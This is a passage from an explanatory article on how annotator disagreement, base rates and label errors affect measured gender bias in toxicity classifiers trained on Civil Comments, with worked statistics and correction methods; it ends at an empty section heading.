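Base rates would also explain why the causal gap hardly changed. Swapping gender words had a larger effect on toxic comments (+2.33 points) than on non-toxic ones (+0.73), but both effects are small. If the share of toxic comments rose from 10% to 15%, the causal gap would rise only from about +0.89 to +0.97 points.

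This explanation fits both results, but nobody has published the base rates for the four ranges. Chen and colleagues chart how many toxic and non-toxic training comments there are at each level of agreement, but they don't print the counts, and most of the chart's cut-offs differ from those used for the bias scores.

A balanced test set would remove the effect of base rates. *FairFlow* (Tokpo, 2024), a study of automatic gender swapping, used a test set of about 1,000 Jigsaw comments with gender and toxicity both evenly distributed. A perfect classifier has no statistical gap on such a set. If researchers balanced each agreement range in the same way and the pattern remained, base rates could not be the cause.

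### Could it be chance?

Chen and colleagues report BERT's statistical gap as −2.79 ± 0.28. The ± covers only variation between the five training runs, which all used the same 5,448 test comments. Another sample of that size would give a somewhat different gap, even with the same classifier.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of comments matters. If the test set has the same gender split as the training data, it contains about 3,199 comments about women and 2,249 about men. With rates of 10% for women and 12.8% for men, the standard error of the gap is

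$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{3199} + \frac{0.128 \times 0.872}{2249}} \approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points, about three times the published figure. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4.5 to −1.1 points. It excludes zero but includes −2.1, the gap of a perfect classifier.

A single agreement range has fewer comments, so its standard error is larger, at about 2 points for 1,000 comments. If the unanimous range has 2,700 comments and the 0.85 to 0.95 range has 1,000, their gaps would have to differ by about 4.7 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. BERT's axis ends at −6, so a difference that large would take up most of the chart. Even that threshold is too lenient, because Chen and colleagues picked out the largest and smallest of the four gaps after seeing the results.

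Chen and colleagues report that measured bias is highest and lowest in the same ranges for all 17 combinations of model and training method in their table of overall results. These are not 17 independent confirmations, because they tested every classifier on the same comments, and chance could produce the same pattern in all of them. For example, if the 0.85 to 0.95 range happened to contain unusually many toxic comments about men, any reasonably accurate classifier would flag comments about men more often there.

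Chance could also explain why only the statistical gap varied. The causal gap compares two versions of the same comment, which removes most of the variation between comments. If a classifier flags only the female version of 1.9% of comments and only the male version of 1.0%, the causal gap is +0.9 points. In a range of 1,000 comments, its standard error would be about 0.5 points, a quarter of the statistical gap's standard error.

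The test set is also too small to check the base-rate explanation using true positive rate gaps. It should contain about 321 toxic comments about women and 272 about men. If BERT catches 70% of them, the standard error of its true positive rate gap is 3.8 points, which is larger than the gap of −2.77. In a range of 1,000 comments, the standard error would be nearly 9 points. There is stronger evidence that BERT wrongly flags non-toxic comments about men more often than those about women, because the test set has many more non-toxic comments. If BERT wrongly flags about 4% of them, the standard error of the 1.28-point difference is about 0.6.

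### Could the comments themselves be different?

Annotators may be unanimous more often on some kinds of comments than on others. A short comment about "my wife" is easy to label, but one annotator in ten might miss a woman mentioned once in a long comment about a court case. If the classifier handles short and long comments differently, its gender gap may differ between unanimous and contested comments even when every label is right.

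Borkan and colleagues found that an early version of the Perspective API was more biased across identity groups on comments of fewer than 100 characters than on all comments together. They attribute this to the training data, where some identity words appeared disproportionately in toxic comments, especially short ones. If Chen and colleagues' classifiers also showed more gender bias on short comments, and if short comments were more often unanimous, the gap should have been largest in the unanimous range. Chen and colleagues probably found the opposite. But nobody has checked either condition, and the comments could also differ in ways other than length.

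The number of annotators is another possible explanation. Only comments with at least seven annotators can have an agreement level between 0.85 and 0.95, whereas the unanimous range also includes comments with fewer. If Jigsaw gave more annotators to certain kinds of comments, such as those it had preselected for mentions of identity, the two ranges would contain different kinds of comments for a reason unrelated to disagreement. A researcher could test this by repeating the comparison on comments with exactly ten annotators, using the identity annotator counts in Hugging Face's *jigsaw unintended bias*.

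The pattern might also depend on the measure and on the threshold for calling a comment toxic. Chen and colleagues broke down only the positive prediction rate gap by agreement level, and did not vary the threshold. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), which compares fairness measures in general rather than for toxicity, found that raising the threshold moved the difference between groups in false positive rates towards zero and the difference in false negative rates towards one. The agreement range with the largest gap might therefore change with the threshold.

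### Has anyone repeated the test?

Nobody seems to have repeated this audit, and no other audit of a text classifier seems to split its results by how much annotators agreed on identity. Later studies use the same comments or similar bias measures, but they either combine clear and contested labels in their results or don't use annotators' gender labels.

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) compares Jigsaw comments that mention men with comments that don't, without separating them by annotator agreement. In its tests, oversampling raised the false positive rate and widened the gap between groups. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of women and men, oversampling reduced BERT's gap on non-toxic comments from 1.28 points to 0.20. The effect of a debiasing method may therefore depend on which groups an auditor compares.

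Al Hakim and colleagues calculated averages across identities from 4,141 Jigsaw comments, so their results don't show whether measured bias differs between clear and contested gender labels. Klu and Sethi filtered their data by how much annotators agreed on toxicity, not on identity.

The later study with the most similar design is *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), which also uses group comparisons and word swaps. It found that training on swapped text made classifiers fairer on non-toxic sentences but less fair on toxic ones. However, it sorts terms for social groups into categories such as gender and religion, so it has no annotator disagreement about gender to examine.

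*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) relates agreement to bias in annotators' judgements of hate speech, rather than to bias in a classifier. The study compared annotators from different social groups judging hate against different targets. For some combinations of annotator group and target, annotators often disagreed, but their errors cancelled out, so they showed no clear tendency to overestimate or underestimate hate. For others, the bias was large even though agreement was high, with a kappa above 0.75.

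## What does disagreement about toxicity add?

True positive rate gaps and the AUC measures of Borkan and colleagues depend on crowd judgements about both which gender a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. The positive prediction rate gap needs only the gender labels, but finding the gap a perfect classifier would have also requires the toxicity labels.

Annotators can split on either question or on both.

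| | Toxicity clear | Toxicity contested |
|---|---|---|
| Gender clear | The comment stays in one gender group and one class, so only the classifier's prediction for it can change a gap. | The comment stays in its gender group but may count as toxic or non-toxic. This can change the true positive rate gaps, the AUCs and the base rates, but not the positive prediction rate gap. |
| Gender contested | The comment stays in its class but may join or leave a gender group. This can change the positive prediction rate gap, the AUCs and the true positive rate gap for its class. | The comment may change group, class or both, so the effect of the gender label on a true positive rate gap depends on the toxicity label. |

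Suppose a classifier flags 80 of 100 toxic comments about women and 80 of 100 about men, so the gap between the two rates is zero. It also flags 8 of another 20 comments. If annotators agree that these 20 are about women but split on toxicity, the gap depends on the toxicity cut-off. Counting them as toxic lowers the women's rate to 88 out of 120, or 73.3%, and the gap to −6.7 percentage points, while counting them as non-toxic leaves the gap at zero. If annotators agree that the 20 are toxic but split on gender, the gap is −6.7 points when they are counted in the women's group and zero when they are excluded.

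If annotators disagree on both the gender and toxicity labels for the same comments, the gender gap appears only when the auditor counts those comments as female and toxic. A stricter rule for either label removes the gap, so an auditor who tightened both rules at once couldn't tell which label was responsible.

Jigsaw used separate annotators for the toxicity and gender questions, so one careless person can't have caused disagreement on both. A comment's wording still could. For example, a gendered insult can leave people unsure both whether the comment is toxic and whom it mentions. Nobody seems to have published how often the two kinds of disagreement occur together in Civil Comments.

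Ties are a problem for toxicity labels too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, report that 66% of the comments they studied from Civil Comments had only four toxicity annotators. They count a two-two split as toxic, whereas Chen and colleagues count it as non-toxic. If 30% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, a panel of four has a 35% chance of labelling it toxic when ties count as toxic and an 8% chance when they don't.

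### Wrong toxicity labels can create a gap

If a classifier treats comments about women and men alike, random errors in the gender labels don't create a gap in its true positive rates, but random errors in the toxicity labels may. The toxicity errors put some non-toxic comments in the toxic class. A good classifier flags few of those comments, so its measured true positive rate falls. It falls more for the gender with fewer toxic comments, because mislabeled comments make up a larger share of that gender's toxic class.

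The table shows this for 10,000 comments about each gender, using the base rates in Chen and colleagues' data (10.0% for women and 12.1% for men). It assumes that annotators wrongly label 2% of non-toxic comments as toxic, regardless of the gender mentioned. A label is wrong if a much larger panel would have voted the other way. The classifier catches 80% of the truly toxic comments and flags 5% of the others.

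| | Women's group | Men's group |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic | 1,000 | 1,210 |
| Truly toxic | 816 | 1,031 |
| Wrongly labelled toxic | 184 | 179 |
| Flagged, out of those labelled toxic | 662 | 834 |
| Measured true positive rate | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The measured gap is −2.7 points, although the classifier treats both genders the same and the annotators were equally careful with both. BERT's gap on toxic comments was similar, at −2.77 points. Base rates can produce such a gap only when some toxicity labels are wrong.

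The 2% is an assumption, so this doesn't show that label errors caused BERT's gap. Yue and Vance found that a single annotator labels 6% of non-toxic comments as toxic when they contain no "you", and 10% when they contain four or more uses of the word. A majority vote should make fewer mistakes than one person, but the error rate for the comments Chen and colleagues used is unknown.

Toxic comments that annotators miss distort the gap for the non-toxic class in a similar way. With the same measured base rates, if annotators miss 20% of the toxic comments about each gender and make no other mistakes, the classifier seems to wrongly flag 7.1% of non-toxic comments about women and 7.6% of those about men.

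### Flipping toxicity labels at random

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested how errors in test labels affect a fairness audit. They trained classifiers on Civil Comments and on several tables of census and bank data. They then kept each classifier fixed and randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels, which for Civil Comments were the toxicity labels.

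Their main measure was calibration error, the average difference between a classifier's scores and the share of comments with those scores that are toxic. Suppose a classifier gives 100 comments a score of 0.10 and 10 of them are toxic, so it is perfectly calibrated on those comments. Flipping 10% of the labels relabels about 1 toxic comment as non-toxic and 9 non-toxic comments as toxic. About 18 comments are now labeled toxic, so the classifier seems to be off by 8 percentage points.

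In every dataset, the calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest, about 1.5 times as large on average. Adebayo and colleagues explain that even a few flips can have a dramatic effect in a small group. However, flipping 10% of the labels changes the same share of each group, so size alone should mainly make the small group's result more variable. The groups may also have started with different base rates or calibration errors, and the same absolute change is a larger percentage of a smaller starting error.

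Adebayo and colleagues took the gender labels as correct and never flipped them, so the factor of 1.5 can't be used to estimate the effect of gender-label error. Wu and colleagues flipped group labels, but in tabular data rather than comments. Nobody seems to have flipped both gender and toxicity labels in the same set of comments.

Real errors are also less random than flips. Yue and Vance found that language models mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 12% of non-toxic comments without a "you" as toxic, and 51% of those with at least four. If comments about one gender use "you" more often, such a model's toxicity labels would be wrong more often for that gender. Suppose 20% of non-toxic comments about women and 30% of those about men contain "you" at least four times, and the rest don't contain it. Haiku would wrongly label 19.8% and 23.7% of them as toxic,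 a difference of 3.9 points. For a single human annotator, the difference would be 0.4 points.

### Who disagrees about toxicity?

Men and women differ slightly in how they rate toxicity. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) compared men's and women's ratings of comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The toxicity scores women gave were 0.043 lower on average, and women agreed with each other a little less than men did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.468 against 0.494).

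Binns and colleagues then trained some classifiers on men's ratings and others on women's, and tested all of them against both. The classifiers caught 46–47% of the comments that men considered toxic but only 42–43% of those that women did. Training on men's rather than women's ratings changed these rates by only 1 point. Replacing men's toxicity labels with women's in the test set therefore lowered the true positive rate by about 4 points, more than BERT's gap between comments about women and men. Binns and colleagues describe the result as more false positives on women's labels, but their true negative rates were similar, and the classifiers instead missed more of the comments that women considered toxic.

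*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* compared how three pools of American annotators rated comments from Civil Comments: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments on a four-point scale. The average ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control pools on 12.5%. The differences went in both directions. Overall, the control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's.

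Some of these differences must be due to chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two panels of five drawn from the same people would differ by a point or more over 10% of the time. But 71% of the comments with a large difference mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those on which the pools' averages were equal. Toxicity labels may therefore be less reliable for comments that mention an identity, which are the ones a bias audit needs. The study didn't form pools by gender, so it can't show whether men and women disagree more about comments that mention women.

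Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) do make such a comparison in *ModelCitizens*. They collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, half from members of the group concerned and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. Outsiders also gave posts about women higher toxicity ratings than women did. Yet annotators as a whole agreed more on these posts than on those about any other group, with an alpha of 0.47. The original posts came from a set of machine-generated statements, and annotators judged whether a post would be toxic to the group it concerned, so the figures may not carry over to news comments.

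If the same tendency exists in Civil Comments, a panel with more men would label more borderline comments about women as toxic. A classifier would probably miss many of these, which would lower its true positive rate for comments about women. The dataset doesn't record annotators' gender, so an auditor can't check whether this happens. The effect could also be the opposite. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* used 136,000 labels from over 8,000 annotators and found that men were among the groups that tended to find less hate than other annotators did.

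### Low agreement and directional bias

That study measures separately how often two groups of annotators disagree and in which direction. Prevalence is the share of labels on which the groups differ. Among those labels, intensity is the share on which one group saw more hate minus the share on which it saw less, so it ranges from −1 to +1.

Suppose men and women label the same 100 comments and differ on 30, a prevalence of 0.30. If men saw more hate in 15 of the 30 and less in the other 15, the intensity is zero. If they saw more in 27 and less in 3, it is 0.8. The groups disagree equally often in both cases, but replacing women's labels with men's would make the data look much more hateful only in the second. Disagreements often cancelled out in the study's data, but when men judged hate against gay people, the intensity was 0.74, so men saw more hate in 87% of the labels that differed.

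High agreement doesn't rule out errors that skew a result in one direction. Yue and Vance studied whether comments become more toxic deeper in a thread of replies. By the crowd's labels, the toxic share falls by 0.12 points per level. They prove that a labeller with very high agreement with the crowd (a Cohen's kappa of 0.9) could still report anything from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65. Similarly, an overall agreement score for toxicity labels can't show whether the errors favour comments about women or about men.

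*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) models these differences instead of averaging them. It predicts how a given group of annotators would judge a comment about a given target group, so users can decide how much weight to give each group's view. But the model needs the target group as an input, so if annotators disagreed about the gender label, it would be unclear which prediction to use.

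### What must stay fixed

To attribute a change in a bias score to the gender labels alone, an auditor has to use the same classifier, without retraining it, and keep its threshold and the pool of test comments fixed. The auditor also has to use the same toxicity votes, with the same cut-off and treatment of ties, and the same bias measure, with the same comparison group for women.

Even with all of this fixed, a new gender rule can change the share of comments in each group whose toxicity is contested. Suppose that under a loose gender rule, the women's group has 100 comments labelled toxic. Annotators all agreed that 70 are toxic, and the classifier catches 90% of these. Annotators split on the other 30, and the classifier catches 50% of those, so its true positive rate is 78%. A stricter gender rule keeps 60 of the unanimous comments and 10 of the split ones, and the classifier catches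 the same percentage of each kind. The rate rises to 84.3%, which could look like the effect of removing wrong gender labels even if every gender label was right. If the auditor weights the two kinds of comment 70 to 30 under both rules, the rate is 78% each time.

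## How should an audit handle contested gender labels?

An auditor can drop contested comments, give them partial weight, try to find the right label, or work out how much they could change the measured bias. Each option makes an assumption about how the classifier treats these comments, which the auditor can't check from the annotators' votes alone.

The invented dataset below has 8,000 comments, each about either women or men, and annotators chose one gender for each comment. A female share of 0.6 means that 60% of a comment's annotators chose female, and 60% of the comments with that share really are about women.

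| Female share | Comments | Really about women | Flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 | 112 |
| 0.4 | 1,500 | 600 | 177 |
| 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 325 |

Four methods give three different gaps:

| Method | Women's rate | Men's rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: female if the share is at least 0.5 | 10.30% | 12.55% | −2.25 |
| Drop the contested comments | 10.00% | 13.00% | −3.00 |
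| Weight each comment by its share | 10.43% | 12.53% | −2.10 |
| Correct the threshold result for wrong labels | | | −3.00 |

With weighting, a comment with a female share of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a comment about women and 0.4 of a comment about men. The women's rate is therefore

$$\frac{300 + 0.6 \times 112 + 0.4 \times 177}{3000 + 0.6 \times 1000 + 0.4 \times 1500} = 10.43\%$$

The correction uses the formula for non-differential errors. With a threshold of 0.5, 10% of the women's group is about men and 15% of the men's group is about women. The measured gap is therefore 1 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.75 times the true gap, so a measured gap of −2.25 gives a corrected gap of −3.

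If the classifier flags 10% of comments about women and 13% of comments about men, regardless of how annotators labeled them, the true gap is −3 percentage points. But its flags might instead depend on the wording that divided the annotators. It could flag 11.2% of comments that 60% of annotators labeled as about women, and 11.8% of comments that 40% labeled that way, whichever gender the comments are really about. The counts in the dataset would be identical, but the true gap would be −2.10 points. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to find out which contested comments are really about women.

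### Dropping comments and varying the threshold

Dropping contested comments is simple, and it works if the classifier treats them like clear comments about the same gender. Otherwise the result only applies to the comments that remain. In the second case above, −3 is the right gap for the 5,500 unanimous comments but not for all 8,000. An auditor who drops contested comments should describe the result as a gap for clear mentions of gender. Long comments and indirect mentions may be badly underrepresented in the remaining data.

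Dropping comments also changes the gap by chance. If the auditor removed 1,000 comments from the women's group and 1,500 from the men's group at random, the gap would typically move by about 0.5 points. The move from −2.25 to −3 is 0.75 points, only slightly larger, so it is weak evidence that the contested comments differ from the rest.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows why such a baseline matters. Tomar's audits used US census data to recommend one of several methods for making a classifier fairer. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels during training changed the recommendation in 37.3% of cases. But rerunning the audit with all labels available and a new random seed and data sample changed it in 53.8%. Without the second figure, a reader could easily mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the missing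 labels.

An auditor can repeat the audit at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1.0 and publish the gap at each one. This shows whether the conclusion depends on the threshold, but the range of results is not a margin of error, because a mention that every annotator missed stays in the wrong group at every threshold.

The auditor also should not pick the threshold that gives the smallest gap. Chen, Kallus and colleagues studied about 17 million US mortgage applications. They guessed each applicant's race from the racial makeup of the neighbourhood and compared the estimated gaps in approval with those based on self-reported race. Thresholding exaggerated the gaps, though usually by less at lower thresholds. They attribute the improvement to errors in opposite directions partly cancelling out, which might not happen in other data. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the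 share of applicants without a race label from 6.5% to 63%.

### Weighting by annotators' shares

Weighting keeps every comment and avoids a sudden change at 0.5. Chen, Kallus and colleagues proposed it for race audits, counting each applicant toward each race by the probability that they belong to it. In their hypothetical example, a lender decides purely by neighbourhood, and weighting gives the true gap of 40 points instead of 100.

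Weighting works there because the lender treats neighbours alike. In another of their examples, each neighbourhood has 100 applicants, and the lender approves race B more often than race A within each one:

| | Race A | Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | 70 applicants, 70% approved | 30 applicants, 80% approved |
| Poor neighbourhood | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 70 applicants, 30% approved |

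The true approval rates are 55% for group A and 45% for group B, a gap of 10 points. Thresholding assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the poor one to group B, which gives a gap of 46 points. Weighting gives a gap of 18.4 points, which is closer but still too large.

Weighting can also make a gap look too small, as it did in the mortgage data. The general result is that the error in a group's weighted rate depends on whether, among cases with the same probability, members of the group get different outcomes from everyone else. In the 8,000-comment dataset, let *s* be a contested comment's female share, *w* and *m* the true rates for women and men, *f* the fraction of comments that are contested and *q* the fraction that are about women. If the classifier responds only to the true gender, the error in the women's rate is

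$$\frac{f \, s(1-s)(m-w)}{q} = \frac{0.3125 \times 0.24 \times 3}{0.525} = 0.43 \text{ points}$$

This is the difference between the weighted rate of 10.43% and the true 10%. The term *s*(1 − *s*) is largest when *s* = 0.5, so evenly split comments cause the most error.

The share of annotators who say a comment mentions women also differs from the probability that it does. Weighting by that share would count 40% of the comment about the missing little girl as something else, although it certainly mentions a girl.

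However, weighting is accurate for a slightly different measure. If every comment were paired with every possible annotator, this measure would be how often the classifier flags the comment in pairs where the annotator sees a mention of women. The share of a comment's actual annotators who see one estimates the share of its pairs that belong in that group, and the errors average out over many comments, even with four annotators each. This requires the annotators to be a random sample of the readers the auditor cares about. Weighting also counts careless clicks as readings.

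### Estimating the right label from individual votes

The share of annotators who tick a label gives every annotator the same influence. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) gives more influence to annotators who seem to make fewer mistakes. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote for each comment, and uses them to estimate how often each annotator ticks "female" on comments that mention women and on comments that don't. It then calculates the probability that each comment mentions women from these rates, re-estimates the rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

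Suppose 12% of comments mention women. Each annotator ticks "female" on 80% of those and on 2% of the others. If two of four annotators tick it, the odds that the comment mentions women are

$$\frac{0.12}{0.88} \times \left(\frac{0.80}{0.02}\right)^2 \times \left(\frac{0.20}{0.98}\right)^2 \approx 9$$

or a probability of 90%, although the share is only 0.5. Missed mentions are much more common than false ones in this example, so two ticks are strong evidence. With one tick out of four, the probability is 4%.

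The probability that a comment mentions women also depends on which annotators ticked "female". It falls from 90% to less than 1% if the two who ticked it also do so on 20% of comments that don't mention women, while the other two tick it on 95% of comments that do and only 1% of those that don't.

Fitting the model requires knowing which annotator cast each vote. VentureBeat reported that Jigsaw's 2019 release added individual annotations from almost 9,000 people, but it is unclear from the report whether these include votes on gender. The competition's files on Kaggle seem to include a separate table of individual identity votes with annotator ids, but an auditor would need to confirm this. Multiplying the published share for each gender by the annotator count on the Hugging Face dataset card gives the number of votes, but not who cast them.

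The standard model also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and that every comment has a right answer. Six of ten annotators ticked "male" for a comment about the "Straw Man" fallacy. With the error rates above, the model would give a probability near 1 that the comment mentions men, because otherwise six annotators would have to have made the same mistake independently. It would also assign a confident label to an ambiguous comment like "Give a man a fish". An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a probability near 0 or 1 as proof that the label is correct.

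### Relabelling a sample and correcting the gap

More careful readers can check a random sample of comments to estimate how many labels are wrong. If the errors are non-differential, the auditor can correct the measured gap by dividing it by (1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of wrong labels in the women's and men's groups.

Dividing the gap by 0.75 also makes its uncertainty a third larger. In the 8,000-comment dataset, the 95% interval runs from −3.64 to −0.86 for the measured gap of −2.25, and from −4.86 to −1.14 for the corrected gap of −3. The factor of 0.75 is also an estimate. If it comes from relabelling 200 comments in each group, its uncertainty widens the corrected interval slightly, to between −4.88 and −1.12. With much worse labels and a factor of 0.2, the interval would be five times as wide as the one for the measured gap. The correction can't make a statistically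 insignificant gap significant, because it stretches both the gap and its interval.

In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of correction on true positive rate gaps. They trained one model to guess from football players' names whether they were English or German, and another to predict from age and ability whether each player earned more than the median wage. Once nationality and wage are known, a player's name should have little relation to the wage predictions, so the errors in guessed nationality were close to non-differential. The true gap averaged 14 points. The uncorrected estimate was off by 8.3 points on average, and a correction based on 250 players with known nationalities reduced this error to 4.6. With 100 such players, the corrected estimate was off by 5.4 points, while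 a gap calculated from those 100 players alone was off by 8.4.

The correction did worse on census data, where the uncorrected estimate was closer to the truth. One model guessed people's gender from details such as occupation and marital status, and another predicted their income from many of the same details, so the gender errors were differential.

A more accurate labeller doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of the gap either. In the same census data, the true gap was −11.5 points. The most accurate of seven gender models (84.5%) gave −12.4, and the least accurate (82.7%) gave −12.0, which is closer to the true gap. A model with 83.8% accuracy was much further off, at −20.5.

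Awasthi and colleagues suggest that crowdsourced labels might have independent errors, which would justify the correction. Gendered insults are a reason to doubt that the errors are independent in toxicity data.

When errors are differential, the auditor should also check how often the classifier flags the mislabelled comments. In the earlier example, the women's and men's groups each have 1,000 comments, of which the classifier flags 120 and 113 respectively. The measured gap is +0.7 points, but 100 comments in the women's group are really about men, and the true gap is −3 points. Dividing the measured gap by 0.9 would give +0.8 points, further from the true gap.

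Suppose the auditor relabels 200 random comments from the women's group and finds that 20 are about men and that the classifier flagged 6 of those 20. Each relabelled comment represents five comments in the group, so the auditor moves 100 comments, 30 of them flagged, to the men's group. The rates become 90 out of 900 for women and 143 out of 1,100 for men, and the gap is −3 percentage points. This correction works even though the labelling errors are related to the classifier's predictions, but it is imprecise. By chance, the sample could easily have contained 4 or 8 flagged comments about men instead of 6, and the corrected gap would then have been about −1 or −5 points.

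### Choosing what to relabel

In the same example, the auditor also has to check the men's group for comments about women. Even if the auditor found no mistakes among 200 comments, the whole group could still contain about 15. In a real audit, the background group may be far larger. In Farahat's study of job advertisements, most of the uncertainty came from this kind of group, where one reviewed record could represent 300.

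Relabelling the most contested comments first saves effort. Awasthi and colleagues needed far fewer known genders when they checked the people their model was least sure about than when they chose people at random. But an auditor who checked only contested comments would miss errors that all the annotators shared. The auditor should therefore include some unanimous comments from every group in the sample, and weight each relabelled comment by the number of comments it represents.

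The readers should not see the classifier's score. When one of Farahat's readers could see a job's salary, the reader's judgements of whether the job was remote tracked pay about three times as steeply as when the salary was hidden. Farahat calls the difference suggestive rather than conclusive. Similarly, a reader who knows a classifier flagged a comment might look harder for an insult to a woman. Hiding the original votes would also keep readers from following the majority.

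Careful relabelling is slow. Khursheed and colleagues had two researchers label 300 parliamentary speeches, which took each researcher about 40 hours. They disagreed on 106 speeches and settled these through discussion. News comments are much shorter, but two readers could still disagree about whether a generic "man" counts, so the readers need a written rule before they start.

Existing labels aren't necessarily a good standard for checking others. When Farahat read the advertisements that the language model seemed to have wrongly labelled as remote, 86% were in fact for remote jobs, and the employers' own entries were wrong.

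### What happened when researchers corrected Civil Comments

TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested corrections on Civil Comments, but the variable with errors was toxicity rather than gender. They compared the Perspective API's toxicity labels with human ones on the comments with identity labels. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly labeled comments toxic more often when they mentioned race or ethnicity. The correlation between its errors and these mentions was only 0.12, but that was enough to change two conclusions.

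The first analysis predicted whether a comment mentioned race or ethnicity from its toxicity and number of likes. With Perspective's toxicity labels, a researcher could have wrongly dismissed a direct relationship between likes and these mentions. The second predicted toxicity from likes and mentions of race or ethnicity. Likes had a small negative effect with Perspective's labels that was not detectable with the human labels. Correcting the results with a random sample of 10,000 human labels worked in both analyses.

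An exploratory script hosted by Community Data Science also calculates how Perspective's errors correlate with the male and female labels. Its comments list correlations only for "white" and "black", about 0.1 each, so they don't show whether the same problem affects gender.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true answer. They used between 100 and 400 correct labels, along with automatic labels that were 72–74% accurate. An error in an explanatory variable is like a wrong gender label in an audit, and an error in the outcome is like a wrong toxicity label in their second example.

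| Variable with errors | Errors related to other variables in the analysis? | Corrections that recovered the true result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | No | regression calibration, multiple imputation, maximum likelihood adjustment |
| Explanatory | Yes | multiple imputation, maximum likelihood adjustment |
| Outcome | No | maximum likelihood adjustment |
| Outcome | Yes | maximum likelihood adjustment |

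Regression calibration replaces each doubtful label with a prediction of the true one. Multiple imputation fills in plausible labels many times and combines the results. Maximum likelihood adjustment, the researchers' own method, uses both possible labels for each unchecked case, weighting each by its probability given the doubtful label and the other variables. A fourth correction, which needs only summary error rates, failed in every simulation.

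The uncorrected result was biased in all four simulations, and it had the wrong sign when errors in the explanatory variable were related to the outcome. Using only the correct labels gave the right answer on average, but less precisely than the best corrections.

To apply maximum likelihood adjustment to gender labels, an auditor would need to model how annotators' votes depend on both the true gender mention and the classifier's prediction. Leaving out the prediction would mean assuming that the errors are non-differential. TeBlunthuis and colleagues assume that the human labels are right, but in a gender audit those labels are in doubt, so the auditor would need a more carefully labelled sample to use as the truth.

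### Limits on the gap when error rates are unknown

Without relabelling, an auditor can calculate the smallest and largest gaps consistent with a given amount of labelling error. In the example with 120 flagged comments in the women's group and 113 in the men's, suppose up to 100 comments in the women's group are really about men, and the labels in the men's group are right. The true gap could then be anywhere from −17.1 points, if all 100 were flagged, to +3.1 points, if none were.

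Further assumptions narrow this range. If the classifier flags between 5% and 30% of the mislabelled comments, the gap is between −3.0 and +2.1 points, which is still too wide a range to show which gender it flags more often.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate such ranges for audits that have only an estimate of each person's group. They show that every gap within the range fits the available data equally well, so collecting more data of the same kind can't show which gap is correct.

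*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) presents a more general method. The auditor chooses how much error to allow and adds anything else known about the data, and a computer searches for the lowest and highest values a fairness measure could take. One of the paper's examples covers errors in the outcome, so an auditor could also use the method to allow for wrong toxicity labels.

The auditor can also calculate how many wrong labels would remove the gap. In the 8,000-comment dataset, the classifier flags 412 of the 4,000 comments in the women's group and 502 of the 4,000 in the men's. If 51 of those 502 comments (1.3% of the men's group) were really about women, and all the other labels were right, the gap would disappear. This figure assumes the worst case, in which the classifier flagged every mislabelled comment, but it is easy to calculate and doesn't require guessing an error rate.

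### How audits of people differ from audits of text

Much of this research concerns people whose race or gender an auditor has to guess, but the same arithmetic applies when wrong labels mix groups of comments. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that when an audit uses guessed race to explain insurance prices, the estimate for each race is a mixture of the true figures for several races. Using data on North Carolina voters, they found that the guesses were wrong more often in some areas than others, and that the errors were still related to prices after they controlled for other factors, so the audit could understate or overstate racial differences in price. Controlling for a comment's length or topic might similarly fail to remove the effect of wrong gender labels.

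Some assumptions of the methods above don't hold for gender labels on comments. People can report their own race or gender, which gives researchers something to check their guesses against, but no equivalent report can settle whether a proverb mentions a man. Researchers who estimate race from surnames can use census data to check whether about 80% of the people given a probability of 0.8 belong to the group, but the share of annotators who chose a label can't be checked this way. A comment can also mention both women and men, while those methods mostly place each person in one group.

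An auditor of Civil Comments can reread the comments and relabel as many as time and money allow. This is an advantage over auditing a lender, where the auditor may have no legal way to learn applicants' race.

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combines a small labelled sample with a much larger unlabelled one. The missing labels are outcomes rather than groups, so the method would suit an audit with clear gender labels and too few toxicity labels, but not one with enough toxicity labels and unclear gender labels. In simulations with 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled cases, its estimates remained unbiased even when the classifier's predictions were random numbers.

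### Is disagreement a mistake?

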